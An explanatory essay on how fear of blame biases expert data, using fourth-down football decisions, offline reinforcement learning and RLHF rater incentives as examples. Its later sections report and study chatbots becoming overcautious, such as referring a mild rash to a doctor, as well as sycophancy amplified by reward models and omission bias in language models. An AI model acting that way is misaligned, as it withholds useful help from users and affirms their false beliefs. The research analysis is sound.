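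Confidence-weighted methods multiply each demonstration or action by a score for how likely it is to be good. In *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) score a robot's movement by whether it heads straight for its target, and report that this raised the success rate by 40.3% on average. In *SynIL*, Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026) score a short stretch of movement by how well a few coordinated patterns can summarise it, because skilled human movement tends to have that structure. Other researchers have used the length and jerkiness of a robot's path, according to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026).

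These scores don't depend on what other demonstrators did, so agreement among experts can't bias them directly. But they measure how well someone carried out an action, not whether it was the right action. A well-struck punt on fourth and 1 could score highly even if punting was the wrong choice.

Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, come closer to the task objective by scoring each demonstration on the total reward it earned and on whether the learner could physically reproduce it. Their method requires knowing the results, and it scores whole sequences of actions rather than individual ones. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most existing methods apply quality scores at a similarly coarse level. Scoring coaches on whole games would give extra weight to every decision to kick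 made by a coach who wins because his players are better.

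## Learning from results instead of choices

Offline reinforcement learning evaluates each action by what followed it, so it doesn't have to assume that the coach chose well. It uses a fixed set of records, each giving a situation, the action someone took, the immediate reward and the next situation. It has to find a good policy from these records without trying any actions itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as attractive where experimenting would be expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. Football records suit it well, and their results also provide the reference point that comparisons of job security lack.

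The learner estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well from then on. Each record provides one estimate:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Applying the equation repeatedly carries the final results back to earlier decisions, much as Romer's calculation carried points back to field positions. If the only reward is 1 for winning the game and γ is 1, Q is the probability of winning. The policy takes the action with the highest Q.

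In the running example, existing models give the chance of winning after a success, a failure or a punt, so the learner only has to estimate how often attempts succeed. Going for it is better if that rate is above 40%. Suppose that coaches who fear blame go for it 44 times in 100. Behaviour cloning learns to go for it 44% of the time. A learner that uses results estimates a success rate of 64%, from about 28 successes in 44 attempts, and goes for it every time. If the same coaches had gone for it only 20 times, the estimate would have been noisier but no lower on average.

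Learning from results makes the coaches' motives irrelevant, as long as they make enough attempts and those attempts resemble the chances they passed up. A bias the coaches share can make attempts rare and limit them to unusual situations.

### When almost nobody tries

Romer's first-quarter data contained only 118 fourth-down attempts, so he used 4,733 third-down plays instead and calculated what each would have been worth on fourth down. For example, a third-down play that fell a yard short would have given the opponent the ball at that spot. Another advantage of third downs is that teams run a play whether or not they expect it to succeed.

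Third-down plays can stand in for fourth-down plays only if the two downs produce similar results. Romer first compared the teams' incentives. For a team on its own 30-yard line with two yards to gain, a 15-yard gain on third down is worth 1.4 times as much as a two-yard gain. On fourth down it is worth only 1.2 times as much, because keeping the ball matters more. On fourth down, the offence should therefore give up some chance of a long gain for a better chance of a first down, and the defence should accept more risk of a long gain to make a first down less likely. Romer saw no reason to think the defence had much more control over the result than the offence, so he expected little bias.

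His comparison with 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts supports this. After adjusting for the score and the betting odds, he found a slight shortfall, equivalent to a success rate about one percentage point lower. More recently, Brill and Wyner (2024) found a similar gap, with teams converting 42.7% of fourth-and-5s and 43.4% of third-and-5s.

Brill and colleagues are more cautious, because players may react differently to the pressure of a fourth down and teams may call different plays. They trained some models on fourth downs alone and others on both third and fourth downs, then tested them on fourth downs that the models had not seen. The best model used both but gave each down its own curve relating success to distance, so third downs mainly help it estimate how much the teams' relative strength matters. The result therefore supports Romer's method less than it first appears to, since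 he treats the two downs as interchangeable.

Adams (2006), in *Estimating the Value of “Going For It” (When No One Does)*, used Romer's data to test whether third downs are a good substitute for fourth downs. In 544 fourth-down attempts from the first three quarters, success fell faster with distance than on third down. Third downs seemed to overstate the chance of success only beyond about 2.6 yards, and the differences were within the margin of error. Adams also simulated 535 fourth-down attempts in the football video game Madden NFL 07. When the defence was set up to stop short gains, the success rate was as much as eight percentage points lower than on third down, but this difference was also within the margin of error.

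Adams's last test gave a different result from Romer's. He modelled each play as a game in which the offence chooses to run or pass and the defence guesses which. Failing hurts the offence more on fourth down than on third, so both sides change how often they choose each option. The resulting success rates were low enough that teams in their own half should generally kick. For example, a team on its own 20-yard line with three yards to go should go for it according to Romer's estimates, but kick according to Adams's model.

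The model assumes, among other strong simplifications, that every successful pass gains 15 yards and every successful run gains exactly the distance needed. Coaches have since gone for it far more often without a fall in the success rate, which counts against the model's more pessimistic predictions. The conclusion in the running example would also survive a large error, because lowering the 64% success rate by eight points still leaves 56%, well above the 40% needed. The margin is much smaller for a team in its own half with three or four yards to go, so Romer's advice there depends heavily on third downs being a fair substitute for fourth downs.

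### When teams try only if they like their chances

Using real fourth downs avoids the substitute but introduces selection, because teams that try often have better chances than teams that kick, as Lopez found on fourth and 1. Daly-Grafstein, in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, treats the results that kicking teams would have had as missing data and estimates them with a Heckman selection model. In its simplest form, the model has two parts:

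the team goes for it if A + u > 0

the attempt succeeds (or would have succeeded) if B + v > 0

A combines the recorded facts that affect the decision, and B combines those that affect success. u and v stand for all the unrecorded factors, and both follow bell curves. Their correlation, ρ (rho), measures the selection. If a coach notices that a defender is limping, he is more likely to try and more likely to succeed, so u and v rise together and ρ is positive.

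Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams in some situation would succeed 55% of the time on average if they all went for it, that 30% of them do, and that ρ is 0.3. The teams that go for it then succeed about 69% of the time, and the teams that kicked would have succeeded about 49% of the time. If the break-even rate is 60%, a learner that uses only the attempts will wrongly recommend that the kicking teams go for it.

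Because v can't be observed for teams that kicked, ρ has to be inferred indirectly. If the success rate drops when the score and the clock push more teams into trying, the teams that would have tried anyway probably had better chances than the rest. This inference is reliable only if the score and the clock don't themselves change the chance of success, and a defence protecting a lead may well play differently. Without such evidence, the correction depends on the assumed bell curves.

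Daly-Grafstein fitted a generalised version to every fourth down from the 2014 to 2021 seasons and found that teams that went for it when they had several reasonable choices were more likely than average to succeed, while teams forced to try by the game situation were less likely to. Raw success rates are therefore too high for short distances and too low for long ones. Sandholtz and colleagues say the overall effect is to make the recommended policies too aggressive, as one would expect if most of the disputed decisions involve short distances.

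How much this changes the advice is less clear. When Adams applied an ordinary Heckman model to the 1998 to 2000 seasons, the corrected fourth-down rates were almost always below the third-down rates, but by at most two percentage points. He warns that the correction depends on the model's assumed form. Still, the selection effect would have to be many times larger to reverse the advice in the running example.

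The same problem arises in courts. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies judges who decide whether defendants should wait for trial in jail or at home. The judge must predict what a defendant would do if released, but the record shows this only for defendants who were released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a person's decision determines whether the outcome, or label, is recorded. Jailing a defendant is like kicking on fourth down, because the result of the alternative is never seen.

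Courts have one advantage over football because cases reach judges more or less at random. A lenient judge therefore releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour helps show how the strict judge's jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Using this and other checks, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime.

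Coaches vary in boldness much as judges vary in leniency. According to Inside Science, Philadelphia went for it 27 times in one season and Miami four. But the league doesn't assign coaches to teams at random, and a coach may be bold because his offence is good. A more timid coach's team might get different results if it went for it.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in missing outcomes by assuming that experts were right wherever nearly all of them made the same decision. That could be sensible for doctors who all send home patients with an obviously minor complaint, but it would be harmful for fourth-down decisions. Wherever nearly all coaches kick, the learner would record that going for it would have failed, so it would learn the coaches' shared bias from data that was supposed to replace their opinions.

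### Why a cautious algorithm punts

Estimates for rare actions are also unreliable, even when the attempts are a fair sample. If teams have tried fourth and 20 twice from some spot and succeeded both times, the raw success rate is 100%. A learner that can experiment will soon discover the error. An offline learner that always chooses the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high, and it can't test them.

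An Inside Science article on Yam's fourth-down research reports a preliminary analysis suggesting that a team would benefit from never kicking. Such a team would go for it on long fourth downs near its own goal line, where there are hardly any attempts to learn from.

The standard protection is pessimism, which means lowering an action's estimated value when there is little evidence about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the rule as

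pessimistic value = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a),

where Q̂ is the ordinary estimate and Γ (gamma) is a penalty that is large where the data are thin. The learner then takes the action with the highest pessimistic value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with learning by experiment, where algorithms do the opposite and raise uncertain estimates so that they will try the action and find out.

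There is a good mathematical case for pessimism, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) sets out for a single choice. Suppose that every action's true value lies within its confidence interval, and the learner picks the action whose interval has the highest lower end. The chosen action is worth at least its own lower end, which is no lower than the lower end for the best action. So

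loss from the choice ≤ width of the best action's confidence interval.

Uncertainty about the other actions does not affect the guarantee. If experts often take the best action, its interval is narrow and the learner is guaranteed to do almost as well as that action. But on fourth down, coaches often avoid the best action. Its interval is then wide, and the guarantee allows a large loss.

In the running example, the true success rate is 64%, so the standard error after n attempts is √(0.64 × 0.36 / n), or 0.48 / √n. Suppose that the value of a punt is already well established, and a rule subtracts two standard errors from the estimated success rate before comparing it with the 40% break-even rate. If the observed rate happens to match the true one, the rule goes for it only if

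0.64 − 0.96 / √n > 0.40,

which requires more than 16 attempts. With fewer, it punts, although going for it is worth over two percentage points of win probability. Even with exactly 16, it would punt about 54% of the time, because anything below 11 successes is too few.

Where coaches go for it half the time, collecting 16 attempts takes about 32 fourth downs. In the parts of their own half where Romer's estimates favoured going for it, coaches did so on seven of 512 fourth downs, so collecting 16 attempts would take nearly 1,200. Nobody went for it on the nine fourth downs from the opponent's 2-yard line. A close decision needs far more attempts. If the true rate is 55% and the break-even rate is 50%, the same rule needs about 400.

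A pessimistic learner can therefore turn a coach's reluctance to go for it into a policy of never going for it, much as behaviour cloning does when it takes the most likely action. Unlike behaviour cloning, a pessimistic learner can correct this with more data, because it will switch to going for it once the data include enough attempts. If coaches never go for it, neither kind of learner will improve.

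Current algorithms apply pessimism in several ways. LCB-Q, one of the methods in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), builds the penalty into each update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) × Q(s, a) + η × (r + γV(s′) − b)

V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation, η (eta) sets how far each record moves the estimate, and b is the penalty. Other popular algorithms have no explicit penalty but consider only actions in the data or similar ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that this restriction is also a form of pessimism.

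Some methods come close to imitation. TD3+BC, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists among the major algorithms, adds a behaviour cloning term to its training objective. *UNIQ* (2026) lowers V, the estimated value of a situation, further when its estimates are less reliable. Its policy copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher Q − V. Lowering V raises that weight, so where data are scarce the policy copies the recorded actions more closely, even if they are nearly all kicks.

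Pessimism can also be applied badly. Two possible worlds might fit the data equally well. In one, going for it gives a 50.2% chance of winning and punting gives 50%. In the other, going for it gives 41% and punting gives 51%. A common method picks the best action for the world where the best achievable result is lowest. That is the first world, so the method chooses going for it and risks losing ten percentage points in the second. Comparing each action's own worst case leads to a punt, which risks only 0.2 points. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses an example of this kind to argue for a more robust rule. Such a rule avoids needless gambles, but the data still lack results for attempts that nobody made.

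A Bayesian learner is a less cautious alternative. It starts with a range of beliefs about the odds, updates them with the data and chooses the option that does best on average across the updated beliefs. Suppose it starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then sees three successes in four attempts. Its average estimate is now 67%, so the learner goes for it. A learner that instead subtracts two standard errors from the observed 75% gets about 32%, so it punts.

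The drawback is that the starting beliefs matter most where data are scarcest. Treating every success rate as equally likely gives an untried fourth and 20 a 50% chance of success, which is far too high. Third-down results would be a much better starting point, whereas coaches' opinions would give the learner the bias it was meant to avoid.

### Recommending only where the evidence agrees

Brill and colleagues handle uncertainty by withholding advice. They create 101 resampled histories, each made by drawing whole games at random, with repeats, and then drawing at random from the drives within each game (a drive is one team's continuous spell with the ball). They refit their model to each history and label the original recommendation according to the share of refitted models that agree with it.

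| Agreement among the refitted models | Label | Share of fourth downs, 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 83% | Confident | 48% |
| 67% to 83% | Lean | 25% |
| Below 67% | Uncertain | 27% |

The size of an estimated advantage is only a rough guide to how certain it is. The researchers were confident in nearly all decisions where the best option led by more than four percentage points of win probability, but they were also confident in a fifth of those where it led by less than one point.

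By the rough calculation used for the running example, 83% agreement would take about four attempts instead of 16, mostly because 83% is a less demanding standard than two standard errors. More importantly, when the evidence doesn't meet the standard, a pessimistic learner recommends the familiar option, while Brill and colleagues recommend neither, so they don't treat a lack of attempts as a reason to kick.

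A policy that runs without supervision still has to choose an option on the uncertain 27% of plays. If it defers to the coach on those plays, it reproduces his bias. Taking the option with the slightly higher estimate avoids that, and the likely loss from a mistake is usually small.

Agreement among the models also doesn't show that they are right. Every alternative history comes from the same records, so if teams tried only when they had hidden reasons for confidence, all 101 models will overestimate the chance of success. Brill and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures the uncertainty from having limited data but not from using a wrong model, and therefore makes the advice look more certain than it is.

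### Deliberate trials

The direct way to fill the gaps is to try the avoided action at random. Deciding by coin flip would make attempts common enough to study and remove selection, because a coach's private confidence couldn't affect which teams tried. Adams described this as the ideal experiment and used the video game as the next best option. The statistician Daniel Nettleton told Inside Science that such an experiment would be revealing but "would never happen".

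Teams would lose few wins by experimenting. In the running example, success and failure are ten percentage points of win probability apart. If the true success rate were only 30%, each attempt would lower win probability by one percentage point compared with a punt, and 16 attempts would lose about a sixth of a win. At the actual rate of 64%, those 16 attempts would gain nearly 0.4 wins. Teams would lose more wins settling a close decision. If it took 400 attempts to learn that the success rate was five percentage points below break-even, those attempts would lose two wins in total, or about a sixteenth of a win for each of the league's 32 teams.

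Experiments sacrifice the least where the refitted models disagree about which option is better. Of the league's roughly 4,000 fourth downs a season, about 1,100 would be uncertain, and flipping a coin on each would produce about 550 random attempts a year. If the better option leads by one point, choosing at random loses half a point on average. These trials would provide little evidence about the 2-yard line, where the estimates clearly favour going for it and the coaches in Romer's study never did. If third downs are a fair guide, a trial there should increase wins.

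The coach would bear most of the burden of the experiment. In 16 attempts like the running example, he can expect about six failures, each in front of a crowd that doesn't know about the coin. If he considers the blame for each failure worse than losing 6.7 percentage points of win probability, the experiment leaves him worse off even though his team wins more often.

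## When experts give judgements instead of demonstrations

An engineer who can't persuade coaches to run experiments could instead ask them which of two options is better. A coach who only gives an opinion won't face a crowd after a failed attempt, so his answer may be franker than his play-calling. Preference learning uses such judgements, and language model developers rely on it heavily. But people who give judgements for a living also have supervisors and contracts, and they may choose the answer that is easiest to defend.

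### How blame enters the reward

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers option i to option j equal the difference between their scores, rᵢ − rⱼ. Suppose that a rater's score for an option is its quality q minus a penalty c × d. Here d measures how exposed he would be if the option turned out badly, and c is his blame cost, now in units of reward. Then

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(qᵢ − qⱼ) − c(dᵢ − dⱼ)])).

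If the raters share the same c, fitting the model to enough of their judgements gives a learned reward of q − c × d, which includes the full blame penalty c × d. The penalty cancels when two options leave the rater equally exposed to blame. A reward model can therefore rank cautious answers correctly against each other, and bold answers against each other, but still make mistakes when comparing a bold answer with a cautious one.

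Suppose a user describes a mild rash to a chatbot. One answer explains how to treat it at home and which symptoms would need a doctor. The other just tells her to see a doctor. The first answer is better by one unit of quality, so raters who considered only quality would choose it 73% of the time. But a supervisor could ask raters why they approved medical advice, and this risk of blame counts against the first answer by 1.5 units. That puts it 0.5 units behind, and raters choose it only 38% of the time.

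The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out what this training would ideally produce:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / λ),

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave each answer half the time, training changes how often it gives the direct answer as follows:

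| Penalty strength (λ) | Trained on raters who consider only quality | Trained on raters who also fear blame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.1 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost never gives one of the answers, even though more than a third of the raters preferred it. In the same way, a cloned policy that always takes the most likely action kicks more often than the coaches it copies.

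Even a small bias can grow in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress, for example after reading distressing material. If a fifth of judgements come from such raters, and stress raises their chance of preferring one kind of answer from 50% to 65%, the overall rate rises only to 53% and the learned reward shifts by about 0.12. With λ at 0.1, this shift raises the model's use of the favoured answer from 50% to 77%.

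Their account of stressed raters is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. But the arithmetic applies to any shared shift in judgement, including one caused by fear of blame. They also show how shared working conditions make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Checks for disagreement between raters won't catch a bias that the raters share.

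In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested the later steps for another bias, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

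Raters are at least partly responsible for this bias. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tend to favour answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. But those raters may have wanted to be supportive, or may have shared the user's mistake. The experiments show that a biased reward can change a model's behaviour, but they do not establish whether raters' concern for their jobs ever causes the bias.

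### Raters who judge by results

Raters can penalise bold choices even when their own jobs are safe, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to perform bypass surgery on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients.

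The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the odds in both versions. Over all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, lower in 9%, and the same in the rest. The same students saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, so the design probably understated the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found that results affected the ratings.

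Baron and Hershey ran four more studies. Students who were asked whether results should count when judging a decision said they shouldn't, but counted them anyway. When the decisions were money gambles, students also rated a choice more highly if the rejected option turned out badly. On fourth down, nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out, so a kick rarely looks bad by comparison.

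Outcome bias can favour either caution or risk, depending on how often each option visibly succeeds. Suppose raters compare pairs of fourth downs from the opponent's 2-yard line, one a field goal attempt and the other a try for a touchdown. They prefer the try if it scores and the kick if it doesn't. By Romer's figures, the try scores three times in seven, so it wins 43% of the comparisons and the reward model ranks it below the kick, even though going for it is the better choice there. The raters have no stake in the game, but their judgements produce the same bias as the coaches' choices.

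Learning from outcomes, as offline reinforcement learning does, avoids this problem because it averages over many outcomes and accounts for how good or bad each one was. Baron and Hershey accept that people can learn the odds from outcomes across a series of similar decisions. It is a mistake, however, to judge whether a choice was sensible from a single outcome when the odds are already known.

Professionals make this error with their own decisions. Lefgren and colleagues studied more than 20,000 National Basketball Association games. *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the researchers, reports that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. But teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and after.

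Coaches even reacted to the other team's luck with free throws, the unopposed shots a team gets after a foul. If the opponents made 80% of these shots instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters for the next game. He can't do much about how well his opponents shoot free throws, and betting markets can't predict it.

BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again* reports an estimate by the same economists that hasty changes after narrow losses lead to about one extra loss per team each season. Outcome bias is the simplest explanation, but fear of blame may contribute. An owner may want to see a response to a loss, and a new line-up is easy to notice.

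### Raters who protect themselves

Some raters have direct reasons to choose a safe answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania et al., 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation, the labelling or rating of data for machine learning. Annotators in these papers often report that clients reject their work without paying when it departs from instructions, and platforms can also penalise them. Munir and colleagues conclude that clients produce some of the apparent consensus by refusing to pay for dissent.

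Workers who rate chatbots face similar pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by journalist Varsha Bansal, based on interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI products. When two raters disagreed, they held a "consensus meeting". One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. The raters' jobs were also insecure, since repeated layoffs in 2025 had cut the workforce to roughly 1,500.

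Google had also stopped letting contractors skip questions outside their expertise, including medical ones. A rater who can't tell whether a medical answer is correct has an obvious reason to prefer one that recommends seeing a doctor, but none of the workers interviewed described doing this. The interviews show that raters were under pressure, but not whether it changed their ratings. Google said that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models.

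Paying for agreement could turn a moderate bias into a complete one. In the rash example, 38% of raters choose the direct answer and 62% the referral, so two raters picked at random agree about 53% of the time. Suppose the company starts paying raters a dollar each time they match another rater chosen at random. A rater who knows these percentages expects 38 cents for choosing the direct answer and 62 cents for the referral. If the money matters enough, everyone will choose the referral. Agreement rises to 100%, which looks like an improvement in quality, but the data no longer show that some raters thought the direct answer was better.

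The payment encourages caution only if caution is already the convention or the guidelines favour it. If raters expected most others to choose the direct answer, the payment would push them towards that answer instead, just as herding could have produced a football league in which everyone went for it.

Research on paying annotators is mostly about getting them to try hard, which is a different problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who chooses a quality level between 0 and 1. Higher quality takes more effort, and a contract links pay to the annotations. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses a bonus for annotators who pass a test on a sample of their work. Because annotators respond strategically, the test improves slowly with the number n of checked answers, at a rate of 1/√(n log n), whereas an ordinary statistical test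 improves exponentially. In the paper's experiments, "golden questions" built into the preference data revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks.

Such a bonus would discourage careless ratings, but a rater can work hard at finding the most defensible answer. Whether the bonus also discourages that depends on where the answers to the golden questions came from. A coach would lose money by favouring kicks if those answers came from win-probability estimates, but if they came from a panel of cautious coaches, the bonus would reward him for sharing the panel's bias.

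### Caution in language models

Researchers have measured a related bias in language models called omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

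A second study, with 474 people, found this again and showed that most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which someone is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. A third study found both biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

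*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of questions to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for a particular result. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, leaving it badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will put it down only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend is about to put it down unless the driver objects. Doing nothing leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second, so Lee and colleagues count recommending inaction in both as omission bias. A model that recommends intervening in both shows action bias.

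| Model | Omission bias | Action bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 17% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% |

The larger model had less omission bias in each of the three families tested in two sizes. Most of these models are small or old, so the rates are a poor guide to current flagship systems. Lee and colleagues chose 218 scenarios on which ethical theories disagree, and these produced more omission bias than the scenarios they left out (about 30% on average, compared with 12%).

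Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias on average. Asking it to answer, argue against its answer and then answer again made the bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with a cautious answer may use its later reasoning to justify that answer.

There is less evidence on where the bias comes from. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a product, and concluded that fine-tuning models as chatbots probably causes the biases. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the comparison included Llama 3.1 before fine-tuning, its chatbot version, and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

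That makes ordinary training text a less likely source of the bias. But chatbot fine-tuning can combine example answers, raters' preferences and the developer's own rules about harm, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Lee and colleagues didn't study which stage of training causes the bias. A developer may want a cautious chatbot, in which case raters who reward caution are doing their job.

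The evidence linking career incentives to model behaviour is therefore incomplete. Annotators report penalties for departing from instructions, and fine-tuning appears to make chatbots favour inaction. But nobody seems to have measured whether raters who fear penalties prefer more cautious answers, or whether a model trained on their ratings becomes more cautious. The comparison between cautious chatbots and coaches who punt is still an analogy. A developer could test the link by randomly assigning raters to secure or insecure contracts, having both groups compare the same answers, and training a separate model on each group's choices.

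Even then, omission bias would be an imperfect measure of blame avoidance, because raters avoiding blame favour whatever they can most easily justify, and that may be an action. Punting is an action, for example, and goalkeepers may find diving easier to justify than standing still.

### Correcting for raters inside the algorithm

One possible correction is to estimate how reliable each rater is. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let the rationality parameter β depend on both the rater and the question:

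P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rater, question) × (r₁ − r₂)))

Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained simulated robots using feedback from four artificial raters, each an expert on different movements. Sending each question to the rater with the highest β (how reliably a rater picks the better option), instead of a random one, raised the average score from 396 to 756 on a balancing task and from 259 to 890 on a walking task. The balancing scores varied widely across only five runs. The algorithm also knew every rater's β, and they acknowledge that this would not be possible with real people.

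The method assumes that raters' errors are noise around the true reward. No positive β can describe raters who choose the better answer about the rash only 38% of the time, just as none can describe coaches who nearly always kick. An algorithm that estimated both β and the reward would infer that the referral was the better answer. It would then treat the raters most afraid of blame as the most reliable, as ILEED would rate insecure coaches as the better experts.

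A better model would give each rater a personal blame cost, as in the formula at the start of this section. The developer could compare anonymous raters with raters whose supervisors check their work. As with secure and insecure coaches, the comparison would give the difference in blame cost between the two groups but not its level in either. Someone would also have to judge how much each answer exposes the rater to blame.

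Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. Their method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, just enough to keep training from making such answers more common. For the rash, a similar penalty of 0.5 on the referral would cancel its lead in reward over the direct answer, and the model would continue to give the direct answer half the time. With λ at 0.25, that share would fall to 12% without the penalty, but unbiased raters would have raised it to 98%.

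The correction also needs a program that can reliably recognise the unwanted answers, and a model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Recognising excessive caution could be even harder, because sometimes the user should see a doctor.

Strategy-proof aggregation addresses deliberate misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategy-proof if no rater can expect a policy more to his liking by misrepresenting his preferences, whatever the other raters report. In symbols,

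Jᵢ(policy if i is honest) ≥ Jᵢ(policy if i misreports),

where Jᵢ is the expected value of the trained policy to rater i. A looser version lets a rater gain up to a small amount ε (epsilon) by misreporting.

The median is a simple example. Suppose five raters think a chatbot should refer 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60% of medical questions to a doctor. If the developer uses the average, 32%, the first rater can bring it down to 30% by claiming to want no referrals. If the developer uses the median, 30%, that exaggeration has no effect.

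The definition assumes that raters misreport because they care what the trained model does. But a rater who is afraid of his supervisor may favour referrals to protect his own record, even if he would prefer a more direct chatbot. The paper also assumes that the raters represent the population whose preferences the model should follow, but users don't share the raters' fear of losing their contracts. If that fear adds 30 percentage points to every rater's figure, the median rises from 30% to 60%.

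## Changing the incentives before collecting the data

Correcting experts' choices after collecting them usually means estimating how much fear distorted them. An engineer can avoid some of that work by collecting choices from experts who have less to fear. The closest thing to a trial of this idea comes from medicine, where doctors may order a test mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit, which is called defensive medicine.

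### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared hospital patients in the US Military Health System, which insures service members, their families and military retirees. Service members can't sue over care they receive from military doctors on a base, but the system's other patients can, and anyone can sue over care at a civilian hospital.

| Patient | Hospital on a base | Civilian hospital |
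|---|---|---|
| Service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Comparing only the service members would mix up immunity with every other difference between military and civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber removed those differences by subtracting the gap for patients who can sue in both places:

effect of immunity = (service members on base − service members off base) − (others on base − others off base)

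*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in records from 2003 to 2013, patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less care overall and 22% less diagnostic testing. Doctors seem to practise defensively mostly when making a diagnosis.

Patients aren't assigned to hospitals at random, so the two groups might have needed different care. In their appendix, Frakes and Gruber predict each patient's treatment from age, sex, diagnosis and similar facts. By that measure, the patients who couldn't sue needed slightly more care than the comparison implies, so a difference in need doesn't explain why they received less. Frakes and Gruber also list 15 base hospitals that closed during the period. Some service members then went to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. After a closure, treatment of service members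 in the area became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to treatment of other patients.

Frakes and Gruber looked at deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents, such as avoidable injuries in hospital, and found no measurable harm from the lighter treatment. NBER cautions that these results are not conclusive. It also notes that service members are healthier than most people, and that military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so they may gain less from an extra test. A civilian hospital that shielded its doctors might see a larger or smaller change than 5%.

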